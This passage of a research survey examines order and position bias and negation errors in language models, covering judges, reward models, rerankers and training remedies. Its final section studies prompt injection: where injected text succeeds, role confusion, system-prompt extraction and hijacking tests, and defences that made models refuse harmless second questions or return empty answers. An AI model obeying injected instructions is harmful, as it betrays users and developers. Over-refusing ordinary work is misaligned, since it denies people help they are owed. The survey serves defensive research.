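| Trained on one random order | 36.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
| Trained on both orders | 36.8 | 39.1 | 27.7 | 42.0 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 28.7 | 43.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| Untrained, pointwise | 25.1 | 42.9 | 26.9 | 46.3 |
| Trained, pointwise | 9.4 | 53.8 | 8.0 | 57.7 |

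On PPE, showing the judge both orders made no difference until the reward linked them, as one would expect if training treats each order as a separate example. On JudgeBench, however, most of the improvement came from showing the second order, and little came from the reward.

The reward may have shifted the judge's bias on JudgeBench from one answer position to the other. Without the reward, the judge scored 63.1% with the answers in the dataset's order and 51.4% with the order reversed. With the reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6%, respectively. In both cases, the prompt included an instruction not to let the order influence the decision.

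Much of the pointwise judge's large advantage comes from the way the table counts unstable verdicts. If an unstable verdict counts as half right, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% on PPE and the best pairwise judge scores 58.3%. On PPE, then, judging answers separately removed the effect of their order without making the judge better at telling them apart. On JudgeBench, the same calculation gives 61.7% and 58.4%, so the pointwise judge was somewhat better at telling answers apart there.

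### Training without correct answers

A model's choices can also become more consistent without anyone knowing the right answers. In November 2025, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters to give each option the same probability in every order. They used a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible kind, and minimised

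loss = Σ (log P − log P̄)² + 0.1 × entropy

P is an option's probability in one order, P̄ is that probability averaged over all the orders, and the sum covers every option and order. Without the entropy term, a model could make the sum zero by giving all the options equal probability. The term penalises that solution because entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal.

Guda and colleagues report that the variance of the option probabilities fell by 58% on average, and that the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed fell by 52%. The second reduction varied widely, and in Qwen2.5-3B the share barely changed on three of four datasets, rising slightly on two of them. The 52% average also relies on one of two conflicting sets of scores that the paper gives for the same fine-tuned Phi-2 model. With the other set, the average reduction is a little over a quarter.

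Llama-3.2-3B changed the most. On QASC, a science test with eight options, the share of answers that changed with the order of the options fell from 65% to 13%, and accuracy rose from 49% to 95%. On MedMCQA, a medical exam, the share fell from 81% to 21%, but so did accuracy, from 37% to 32%. The probabilities on MedMCQA had almost stopped varying with the order, yet a fifth of the answers still changed. That can happen only if the leading options have nearly equal probabilities, which suggests that the model moved towards the solution the entropy term was meant to block.

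The adapters had unpredictable effects on other tests. The Phi-2 adapter trained on MedMCQA raised accuracy on QASC from 16% to 93%. The Llama-3.2-3B adapter for telecommunications questions lowered accuracy on QASC from 49% to 14%, about the level of guessing. With that adapter, nearly every answer changed when the options were reversed.

### Random order during training

The easiest precaution is to shuffle the order of the answers in the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did this for Rubric-ARM, which combines a model that writes criteria for a task with a judge that applies them. They tested judges with every pair of answers in the dataset's order, then with every pair reversed. On a test of instruction following, RRM-7B, a reasoning judge from other researchers, scored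 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, a difference of 46.2 points. With the order chosen at random, it scored 51.0%, which made it look weak rather than heavily biased.

Rubric-ARM's accuracy changed by an average of 1.3 points over six tests, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, which Xu and colleagues credit for the smaller change. Rubric-RM, an earlier system with only supervised training, changed by 2.5 points, so reinforcement learning with shuffled answers can explain little of the gap between Rubric-ARM and RRM-7B. Stable accuracy is also weaker evidence than stable verdicts, because individual verdicts can change while accuracy stays the same.

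When the researchers use Rubric-ARM as a judge to train another model, they query it with the two responses in both orders rather than rely on it being unbiased. For preference training, they discard pairs on which the verdicts disagree. In reinforcement learning, a response earns a reward of 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one and 0 if it loses in both. A judge that always picks the first response therefore gives every response 0.5, so the trained model learns nothing from it but isn't misled.

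### Reward models that favour a position

Many developers train models with a reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a single score. Because it scores each response separately, as a pointwise judge does, the order of responses can't affect the score. But if the prompt contains a list of options, the score can still depend on the chosen option's position in that list.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found position bias in all five reward models they tested, including one at the top of a public leaderboard. They moved the correct option through positions A to D, and in another test placed it first or last in a run of ordinary text. Results varied by 2 to 28% across positions. An older model based on DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and each of the newer models favoured at least one position.

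A model could learn such a preference during training. If a reward model gives a higher score to responses that name the last option, reinforcement learning makes those responses more likely, whatever the option says. The effect should be greatest on questions where the reward model doesn't reliably separate right options from wrong ones, because little else then affects the scores. A program that checks answers against a key wouldn't introduce this preference. Fein and colleagues didn't train any models with the biased scores, so it is unknown whether, or how strongly, trained models pick up the bias.

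They did find a partial remedy that needs no retraining. They averaged the reward model's final vectors for two contrasting sets of examples and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, that tracks the unwanted feature. They then removed that direction from every vector h before the model computed its score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

This significantly reduced the variation due to position in three of the five models. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the other two models, the bias may not lie along a single direction.

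### Balanced choices that are still unstable

A model can treat every position equally on average and still change its answers whenever the order changes. Bito, Ren and He showed this in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (August 2026), using models that rerank recommendations. A simpler system selected 25 films or books for a user, and each model ranked them 20 times, with the list randomly shuffled before each ranking.

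The researchers measured exposure, which is how often an item at a given input position ends up in the top five. With 25 items, an even spread means 20% for every position. They also measured how well the rankings agreed with one another using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Instability is how much the preference between two items depends on whether each was near the start, middle or end of the input. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on films.

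| Method | Instability | Agreement (τ) | Relevant item in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.64 | 55.6 |
| Combine three shuffled runs | 0.30 | 0.75 | 54.8 |
| STELLA | 0.83 | 0.12 | 59.2 |
| Pick one item, reshuffle, repeat | 0.20 | 0.83 | 56.3 |

STELLA first measures how a model's choices depend on position, then uses those measurements to correct its estimate of which item is best. It evened out exposure and put a relevant item in the top five most often, but its rankings hardly agreed with one another, and its preferences were the least stable for all three models on both datasets. Picking one item at a time gave stable rankings and fairly even exposure, but required 25 runs per list.

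The instability scores are probably too high for every method. A pair of items can occupy nine combinations of start, middle and end, so 20 orders provide only about two rankings for each combination, and chance alone will produce large differences. Kendall's τ doesn't have this problem, and it ranks the methods the same way.

Even exposure is a weak requirement, since a program that ranked the items at random would also meet it.

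STELLA corrects a model's output without training, but a training objective that only balanced a model's choices across positions would have the same shortcoming. UniBias, which switches off the parts of a model that favour particular labels, showed a similar problem in the PA-GRPO experiments. Across JudgeBench, it reduced the imbalance between Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy when the better answer was A and when it was B from 0.216 to 0.050, the lowest of any method tested, but the model's consistency on individual pairs fell from 34.8% to 23.0%.

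## Negation errors and what training does to them

A model makes a negation error when it keeps an answer that the negation should change, such as picking an allowed input when the latch question asks for one that is *not* allowed. This is nearly the reverse of an order bias, where the model changes its answer even though only the order is different.

In recent experiments, adding "not" nearly always moved a model's scores in the right direction, but often by too little to change a strong default answer. These results mostly rule out the explanation that models overlook the word.

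*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises two 2023 studies that found a more basic failure in handling negation. Truong and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Only instruction tuning reduced the problem. García-Ferrero and colleagues built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that fine-tuning helped but did not fully solve the problem.

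### How often models repeat the answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 105,048 paired prompts. Each pair has an ordinary prompt, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and the same prompt with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" added. The material comes from six older benchmarks covering facts, reasoning about invented people, and images. Each model answered the two prompts separately, and a language model judged whether the answers meant the same thing.

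The table gives the results in percent. The repetition rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the negation. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that were still of the type the question asked for, such as another city.

| Model | Correct without negation | Same answer repeated | Right kind, if changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
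| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |

Larger models do better within the Gemma 3 family, unlike among the models of 2023. But all six open models are instruction-tuned and still show a great deal of repetition, whatever effect the tuning had.

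The six open models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them. The strength of this relationship varied by model.

Models also favour certain answers to negated questions of a given type. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model repeated the original answer more often when it was the favourite. This result may be partly circular because the researchers identified the favourites from the same test answers. An answer can therefore become a favourite because the model keeps repeating it.

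Yoon and colleagues do not report whether the models reasoned before answering. They measure confidence from the answer's tokens, which suggests the open models answered without reasoning first. A model that first wrote "the capital is Madrid, so I need another city" might do much better. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how models perform in thinking mode.

A more serious objection is that hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?" A person who saw the question might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. The model that checked the benchmark's questions was told to judge whether they were grammatical and clear, and to pass them even if they were unusual. Some of the repetition may therefore be a sensible guess at what the user meant.

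This can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the six sources uses unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", instead of questions. A "not" is much less likely to be a slip in these, yet all eight models repeated the original answer more often on them than on the factual questions in PopQA, the largest source. The two sets cover different facts, so the comparison is rough.

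### The default answer and where it comes from

Better evidence comes from prompts in which "not" is natural and necessary. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters each on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Its 162 questions, each worded four ways, make 648 pairs of negated and ordinary prompts. The models had to score a suitable next word ("dog") higher than the word that would fit without the negation ("frog"), so guessing would be right half the time.

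The models were right on 92–97% of the ordinary prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Negation still moved the scores in the right direction in 95–98% of the pairs. For example, "dog" gained on "frog" when the prompt changed from "is indeed an amphibian" to "is not an amphibian". But in about half of the cases, the gain was too small to put the correct answer ahead.

To find out what kept "frog" ahead, the researchers chose a layer and, from that layer onward, let the last token attend only to itself and the first token. The first token in these prompts is a start marker without content, so the later layers could no longer bring in anything from the word "amphibian". The table shows accuracy in percent.

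| Base model | Ordinary prompts | Negated prompts | Negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

Removing part of the network made every model better at negation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late attention heads promote words that usually go with "amphibian" whether or not a "not" precedes it. The gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure the gains. Even with the best layer, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the late heads are only part of the problem.

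The shortcut seems to form early in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues ran their test on OLMo-2 checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply in the early steps, then partly recovered and levelled off. A model guessing at random would have stayed near 50%, so the fall suggests a learned preference for the affirmative answer. Adding "not" already changed the scores at an early stage.

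This origin separates negation errors from the primacy that appears in untrained networks. A network with random weights does not associate "amphibian" with "frog", so the model has to learn this default answer before it can cause errors. The checkpoints don't show which texts teach the shortcut, but ordinary writing could, since most sentences that mention amphibians and frogs together contain no negation.

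Little is known about how post-training affects the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues tested only base models, and Yoon and colleagues did not test any base model alongside its tuned version. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, as a base model in one and a tuned model in the other, but their prompts and scoring differ too much to compare the results. To find out, someone would have to test the same negated prompts at each training stage, as Gupta and colleagues did with hints.

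### Two accounts of the mechanism

Researchers have proposed two ways a model could handle "not an amphibian". It could build a representation of the whole phrase, which then promotes mammals and birds, or it could promote animals in general and suppress the amphibians. Zhou and colleagues call these construction and suppression, and find both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with construction more prominent.

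In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the position of the negated phrase within the first few layers. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the phrase was negated. Attention around layer 14 then carries the combined meaning to the last token, and switching off attention in those layers sharply reduced accuracy. When researchers translated the output of the middle layers directly into words, it favoured "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

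To count such cases, they had a language model read the ten most favoured words from each of nine layers. It found at least one word related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of the examples. Among the ten most disfavoured words, it found one related to the original concept in just over 30%. A single match among 90 words is easy to find, so the 80% figure is weak evidence by itself. The difference between the two figures is more informative because both come from the same test.

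Yoon and colleagues give a different account, based mainly on Gemma 3-12B. They also find that "not" acts indirectly, first influencing the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of") and through them the last token. In the middle layers, the negation shifts the last token's vector in much the same direction whatever the question is about. When they subtracted that average shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases in which it had negated successfully. The effect was weaker elsewhere, and in Qwen3.5-9B the same operation at one fixed layer raised the share of original answers from 1.1% to only 11.6%.

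According to Yoon and colleagues, the shift has three consequences in the later layers:

- Some attention heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons, units in the part of a layer that processes each token separately, favour particular cities such as Paris.

The favoured cities tend to be the same whichever capital the question is about. The model therefore seems to make the original answer less likely and a favourite more likely, rather than work out which answer to exclude and choose among the rest. This fails when the change is too small or the favourite happens to be the answer it should avoid.

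In failures, the same changes were present but weaker. When the model succeeded, one important attention head put 36.3% of its attention on words like "Spain" in ordinary prompts and 8.6% in negated ones. When it failed, the figures were 38.1% and 17.2%. The researchers strengthened the changes in 606 failures by doubling the negation's effect on 256 neurons and removing the contribution of five retrieval heads. The model still repeated its answer in 57.6% of these cases, and nearly all of the improvement came from the neurons. In a related test on successful cases, doubling the neurons' changes mostly lowered the original answer's probability, and slightly lowered the alternative's too. The neurons are therefore at least as important for suppressing the original answer as for promoting a favourite answer.

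In both accounts, the model registers the "not", carries its effect through the words it modifies, and changes the scores of both the original answer and its alternatives. The accounts disagree on whether the promoted alternative depends on what the prompt excludes. "Solid" is an answer to "not gas" in particular, while "Paris" would fit a negated prompt about the capital of almost any country except France.

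Differences between the prompts may explain much of this disagreement. "Not gas" and "not in Asia" have natural opposites that a model can learn as separate meanings, but "not the capital of Spain" has no opposite, and every other city is a correct answer. A model could construct the opposite meaning when there is one and otherwise default to an answer it tends to produce.

They also disagree on why negation fails. Zhou and colleagues blame separate heads that override a correct computation, while Yoon and colleagues say the correction is too weak. These could be two descriptions of the same event. A head that draws on "amphibian" to promote "frog" works like one that draws on "Spain" to promote "Madrid". If the negation fails to suppress such a head, one could call the result either a shortcut or insufficient suppression. Switching off late attention on the questions about capitals would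 show whether the same heads are involved, but nobody has reported that test.

The link between confidence and repetition is still only a correlation. If confident answers survive because the retrieval heads support them more strongly, those heads should give more support in failures than in successes. Yoon and colleagues measured this in four models and found no such difference. In Gemma 3-4B, the support was lower in failures.

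### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used the correlation to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change in the logits that "not" already causes and exaggerates it until another answer wins by a set margin:

target = original + β × (negated − original)

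Here "original" and "negated" are the untrained model's logits for the two prompts, and β is at least 1. The required margin is a constant α times the gap between the two highest logits on the original prompt, so a more confident original answer requires a larger correction. The method uses the smallest β that reaches the margin, up to a limit of 20.

Suppose Madrid has a logit of 10 and Paris 6 on the original prompt, and adding "not" changes them to 8 and 7, so Madrid still has the higher logit. The original gap is 4, so with α = 0.5 the required margin is 2, and doubling the change is enough. Yoon and colleagues set α to 1, which makes the required margin 4.

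| | β | Madrid | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Negated prompt | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Target for a margin of 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Target for a margin of 4 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 8.67 |

If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of Paris would rise from 27% on the negated prompt to 98% in the last row. If Madrid had started at 12 and fallen to 10, the gap would have been 6 and β would have needed to be 4.

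The model then trains to match the target probabilities at the first token of its answer. A second term in the objective penalises changes to its answers to ordinary prompts. The training data never includes a correct alternative, so the method depends entirely on the model's existing reaction to "not". If that reaction is zero or can't produce the margin, the target stays at the model's own negated logits.

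The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA. They compared ALiT with three standard methods, all with the same protection for ordinary prompts. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer without specifying a replacement. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. DPO raises the probability of the borrowed answer relative to the original.

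The table gives percentages for new PopQA questions and for the other five benchmarks. "Usable" is the share of answers that both changed and were of the right kind, which is the product of two rates in the paper. "Variety" is 100 minus the share taken by the most common answer within each category.

| Training | PopQA changed | PopQA usable | PopQA variety | Others changed | Others usable | Others variety |
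|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 58.0 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 45.4 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 76.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 96.8 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 53.9 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 51.6 | 84.5 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.2 | 83.7 |

All four methods nearly eliminated repetition on PopQA, but unlikelihood training and DPO did so largely by making the answers unusable. Both left the model with fewer usable answers than before training. Both can satisfy their objectives by making the original answer very improbable, and neither does enough to keep the replacement sensible.

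Supervised fine-tuning produced slightly more usable answers than ALiT, but almost always the same ones. Its variety of 8.0 means that one stock answer made up 92% of the responses in a typical PopQA category. This probably happened in part because the researchers drew the training answers at random from the other answers to questions of the same type. No answer should have become much more probable than the rest, so a slight lead in probability was enough to make one of them the stock answer.

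A model that favours one answer under negation will be wrong when that answer is the one to avoid. On questions where the favoured answer was also the original answer, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised it to 40.2%, and to 67.1% on the remaining questions. Both ALiT figures are well below its overall rates in the table, so they must come from a different weighting or set of questions. They still suggest that ALiT leaves much of the problem in place when the favoured and original answers are the same.

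ALiT and supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered the average score on four general benchmarks, from 78.0% to 77.7% and 77.0% respectively. Accuracy on the original questions barely changed under any method.

These results cover one model and one kind of test. The five other benchmarks differ from PopQA in subject, and two use images, but they contain the same four negating expressions inserted by the same rules. A model could learn to avoid its first answer whenever a short question contains one of those expressions. Nobody has shown that ALiT helps with a "not" in an exam question, a contract or an instruction. Yoon and colleagues also report only how the trained model answers, so it is unclear whether training strengthened the original mechanism or added a new one.

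Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, suggest that models may fail at negation because attention-based networks cannot suppress a concept once the prompt has activated it. But a small adapter trained on about 15,000 pairs made Gemma 3-12B reject its original answer in most cases, without any change to the network's design. Gemma could already suppress the answer to some degree, and the training strengthened that ability.

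### When "not" is ambiguous

Researchers often test negation with yes-or-no questions, but the wording can make a model look far worse than it is. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models simple inferences about probability, with reasoning turned off where possible and at the lowest setting for GPT-oss. In a typical prompt, they stated that Savir must be at the party, then asked whether it is correct that Savir will probably be there. They negated questions with either "Is it incorrect that ...?" or "Is it not correct that ...?"

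The models answered 52.3% of the questions correctly with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%. But "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" is ambiguous. English speakers often use such a question to invite agreement, in which case "yes" means that Savir will probably be there, but the benchmark counts that answer as wrong.

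If Sonnet 4.6 had simply been confused by these two-answer questions, it would have scored about 50%, not 17.5%. It evidently read most of them as requests for agreement, and on that reading it was right 82.5% of the time. The largest drops were in strong models such as Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. Models that gave nearly the same answer to every question, whether "yes" or "no", had little accuracy to lose. So most of the gap between the prefix and "not" reflects the ambiguity of English rather than a failure to process negation.

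The unambiguous prefix gives a fairer estimate of how much negation lowers accuracy. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by roughly 16 points, from about 69% on "Is it correct ...?" and "Is it valid to conclude ...?" to 52% on "incorrect" and "invalid". Even this figure combines the effect of negation with that of a preference for one answer. DeepSeek-R1-14B, for example, answered "yes" to 94% of the questions with a prefix. Such a preference resembles label bias, and it was visible in the questions without any negation.

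### Negated moral judgments

The most alarming results on negation come from moral dilemmas, and they require the most careful interpretation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. The model had to agree or disagree with one of two proposals, "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The paper counted disagreement with the negated proposal as endorsement of the robbery.

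By this measure, four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters endorsed the proposed action 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". With a longer wording, "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", the rate reached 100%. Elkins and Chun warn that the longer wording also adds a goal and a condition, and a model may well disagree with not saving the daughter.

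In the answers behind the 77% figure, the models agreed with "should" proposals 24% of the time and with "should not" proposals 23% of the time. Models would produce this pattern if they ignored the "not", but also if they disagreed with about three quarters of all proposals regardless of content. The two rates can't show which explanation is right, though Elkins and Chun describe the pattern as blindness to negation.

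The small models answered consistently in one example that the paper describes as ignoring the negation. In this military dilemma, they endorsed firing on a building 100% of the time under both the plain and the negated proposal. Under the paper's own scoring, this means that they always agreed with "should fire" and always disagreed with "should not fire".

The numbers fell further when two annotators read 198 responses, including the models' reasons. Of the 102 responses the scoring had counted as endorsements, 39 did not support the action, and 25 of those argued against it. The required format contributed to these contradictions because the model had to give its verdict before its reasoning. Across all 16 models, the annotators estimated real support for the action at 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a much smaller difference, and in the opposite direction.

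*Syntactic Framing Fragility*, the companion audit of 23 models, reports endorsement rates of 80% and 97% for small open models under the two negated wordings. It uses the same scoring but not the human coding, so these rates are also upper limits.

Some of the instability is real, and it isn't confined to small models. In the robbery dilemma, the American commercial models agreed with "should rob" 40% of the time but disagreed with "should not rob" 98% of the time. A fixed habit of disagreeing can't explain this, because it would make the models reject both proposals about equally often.

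Some models answer more consistently when they reason. Elkins and Chun measured how far a model's endorsement rate varied across four wordings of the same dilemma. The average spread was 47 percentage points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points for the version that reasons. In the companion audit, other model families improved less, and in some dilemmas reasoning made the answers less consistent. The two versions of a model may differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

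Both audits measured models' opinions about what someone else should do. Elkins and Chun point out that this differs from obeying a prohibition, such as a system prompt line that forbids an action. A model could disagree with "He should not rob the store" and still follow an instruction not to help with a robbery, and neither audit tested whether it would.

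## How prompt attacks relate to these biases

A rule such as "never reveal the password" is useful only if the model follows it even when the prompt also contains a request for the password. In a prompt injection, someone puts text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, train models on harmless imitations of these attacks. In one, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contain the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The model should give the recipe and ignore the question. In a real attack, the added text might be an instruction to send private files to a stranger.

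A prompt attack could relate to an order bias in three ways. It could use the bias directly, by placing text where the model gives it extra weight. The attack and the bias could share a cause, for instance if the model has no reliable record of who wrote each part of a prompt and uses position as a clue. Or they could only look alike.

The basic test places the same attack text at several positions and keeps everything else fixed. If the attack works equally well everywhere, it only resembles an order bias. If its success varies, position matters, but this test can't distinguish an attack that exploits the bias from one that shares a cause with it. Distinguishing them requires a further experiment, such as changing the model's position signals or measuring which source the model assigns the text to.

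### The same text in different places

*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt attacks on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools and reading files, messages and web pages. Moving the same attack text within a document changed its success rate by about 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of task. The kind of source containing the text had a larger effect, and the order in which the agent read its sources had almost none.

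The 12-point difference comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Even at the least effective position, the text succeeded about 40% of the time in that test, so position bias can explain only a small part of its success. In GPT-5.4, position made a difference of less than 4 points.

The reading-order result is also evidence against the idea that the attacks directly exploit a general position bias. Changing the order in which an agent reads its sources moves the inserted text within the prompt, so a general preference for early or late text should change the result. The researchers found little change in 1,440 tests, but attacks rarely succeeded in that part of the study, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

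*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested text hidden in papers that a model had to review. With Gemini-3-Flash as the reviewer, the location of the text mattered much more than how often it was repeated, but its wording mattered most.

Whoever sets the order of the answers shown to a position-biased judge or reranker can also give one of them an unfair advantage without inserting any text. The standard countermeasure is to accept a judge's verdict only if it holds in both orders.

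### The system message or just the start of the prompt

Chat prompts divide text by role. The system message contains the developer's instructions, the user message contains the request, and tool output contains material from external sources. The system message normally comes first, so a model trained to obey it could learn to recognise the system role or simply to obey whatever is near the start.

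Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the system message is an instruction to classify a question by whether it calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical", because the model should classify the question rather than answer it. The training data contained no attacks, so the models couldn't pass the later attack tests by recognising familiar ones.

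The first shortcut the researchers found depended on task type, not position. The fine-tuned model treated certain types of task as instructions, and its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model much more resistant to attacks.

That model still depended on how close an instruction was to the start. In a simplified attack test, its accuracy was 100% when the main instruction opened the system message, but fell below 50% when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came first. The same sentences had a much smaller effect when they came after the main instruction.

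Extra sentences add meaning as well as distance, so Wang and colleagues also tried inserting empty tokens. They then changed only the position numbers, so that the main instruction appeared further from the start. Both changes made the model less likely to follow that instruction. The second result is the best evidence that position itself affects which instruction a model follows, because the words, their order and the causal mask stayed the same. The effect must therefore have come through the positional encoding.

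The proposed remedy also changes the position numbers. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models with the first user token at position k + 1 + d instead, with d set to 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma in their first comparison. The table shows the percentage of attacks that Llama resisted. In the first three tests, the attacker tries to extract the system message, and in the last, the attacker tries to make the model grant access without the password.

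| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original examples | Original examples, position gap | Exchanged examples added, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4 | 33 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4 | 33 | 37 | 72 |

The gap helped on three tests and hurt on one. Better training data helped at least as much on every test, and far more on the last two. In Gemma, the gap raised resistance from 70% to 92% on the extraction test and from 37% to 50% on the hijacking test, while resistance on the other two tests was already at or near 100%. Wang and colleagues report that the gap also made models trained with the exchanged examples rely less on nearness to the start. The gap had little effect on ordinary use; Llama's accuracy on normal password checks fell from 98% to 96–97%.

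They suspect that the shortcut is easy to learn because pretrained models already mark the first tokens strongly, as in attention sinks. If this guess is right, the shortcut and ordinary primacy have a common cause.

### Position as a clue to the speaker

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for role information inside the models. They put the same web texts between the markers for each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's vectors. Because the texts were identical, the classifier could learn only from differences the markers caused.

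When Ye and colleagues applied the classifier to other prompts, text looked less like a system message the later it appeared, and inserting system markers made no difference. They suggest this is why long system messages lose authority. Writing style had a similar effect. In four models, text written like a user's request still scored 76–88% on average as user text when the markers labelled it as tool output.

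These results favour a common cause, in which models use both position and style as clues to who is speaking. But a classifier can only show that the vectors contain this information, not that the model uses it. For position, the evidence that models do use it comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments with changed position numbers in small fine-tuned models. The attention heads that make models follow a user's hint may also help them follow injected text, but this is conjecture.

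### Defences that learn a position

Training against prompt attacks can create a new position bias. SecAlign, an earlier defence, uses preference training to favour responses that answer the user over those that answer injected text. Its simulated attacks always came at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught Llama-3.3-70B to ignore the last instruction in its input, even when that was the user's request. The model sometimes returned an empty answer.

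They then put about half of the simulated attacks at the beginning of the data. On AgentDojo, a test of tool use, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1.9%. The model without a defence completed 59.8% of the tasks, and 14.7% of attacks on it succeeded.

Varying the position was not enough by itself. The completion rate was still 15.5% when the training responses came from an older model instead of Llama itself. The best version also completed more tasks than the undefended model, so its training must have done more than prevent a positional bias.

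Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless questions in one prompt. After training with StruQ, a defence against prompt attacks, Llama-3 refused 6% of the exam questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Without the defence, it refused 4% of those placed second. Li and colleagues call this position bias, but the model may instead refuse the second question because defence training teaches it to distrust additional tasks. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

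Separate detectors can have the same weakness. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) found that detectors trained on attacks at one position did much worse on attacks at other positions. This dependence is avoidable, though. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025), a different detector's accuracy differed by less than half a point between text at the beginning of a document and text in the middle.

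Position can also affect how well a defence works. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) adds a few specially trained vectors to the prompt, which work far better at the start than at the end. The paper hypothesizes that vectors at the start have more control over the output. That would fit the advantage that the causal mask gives early tokens.

### Training on ranked instructions

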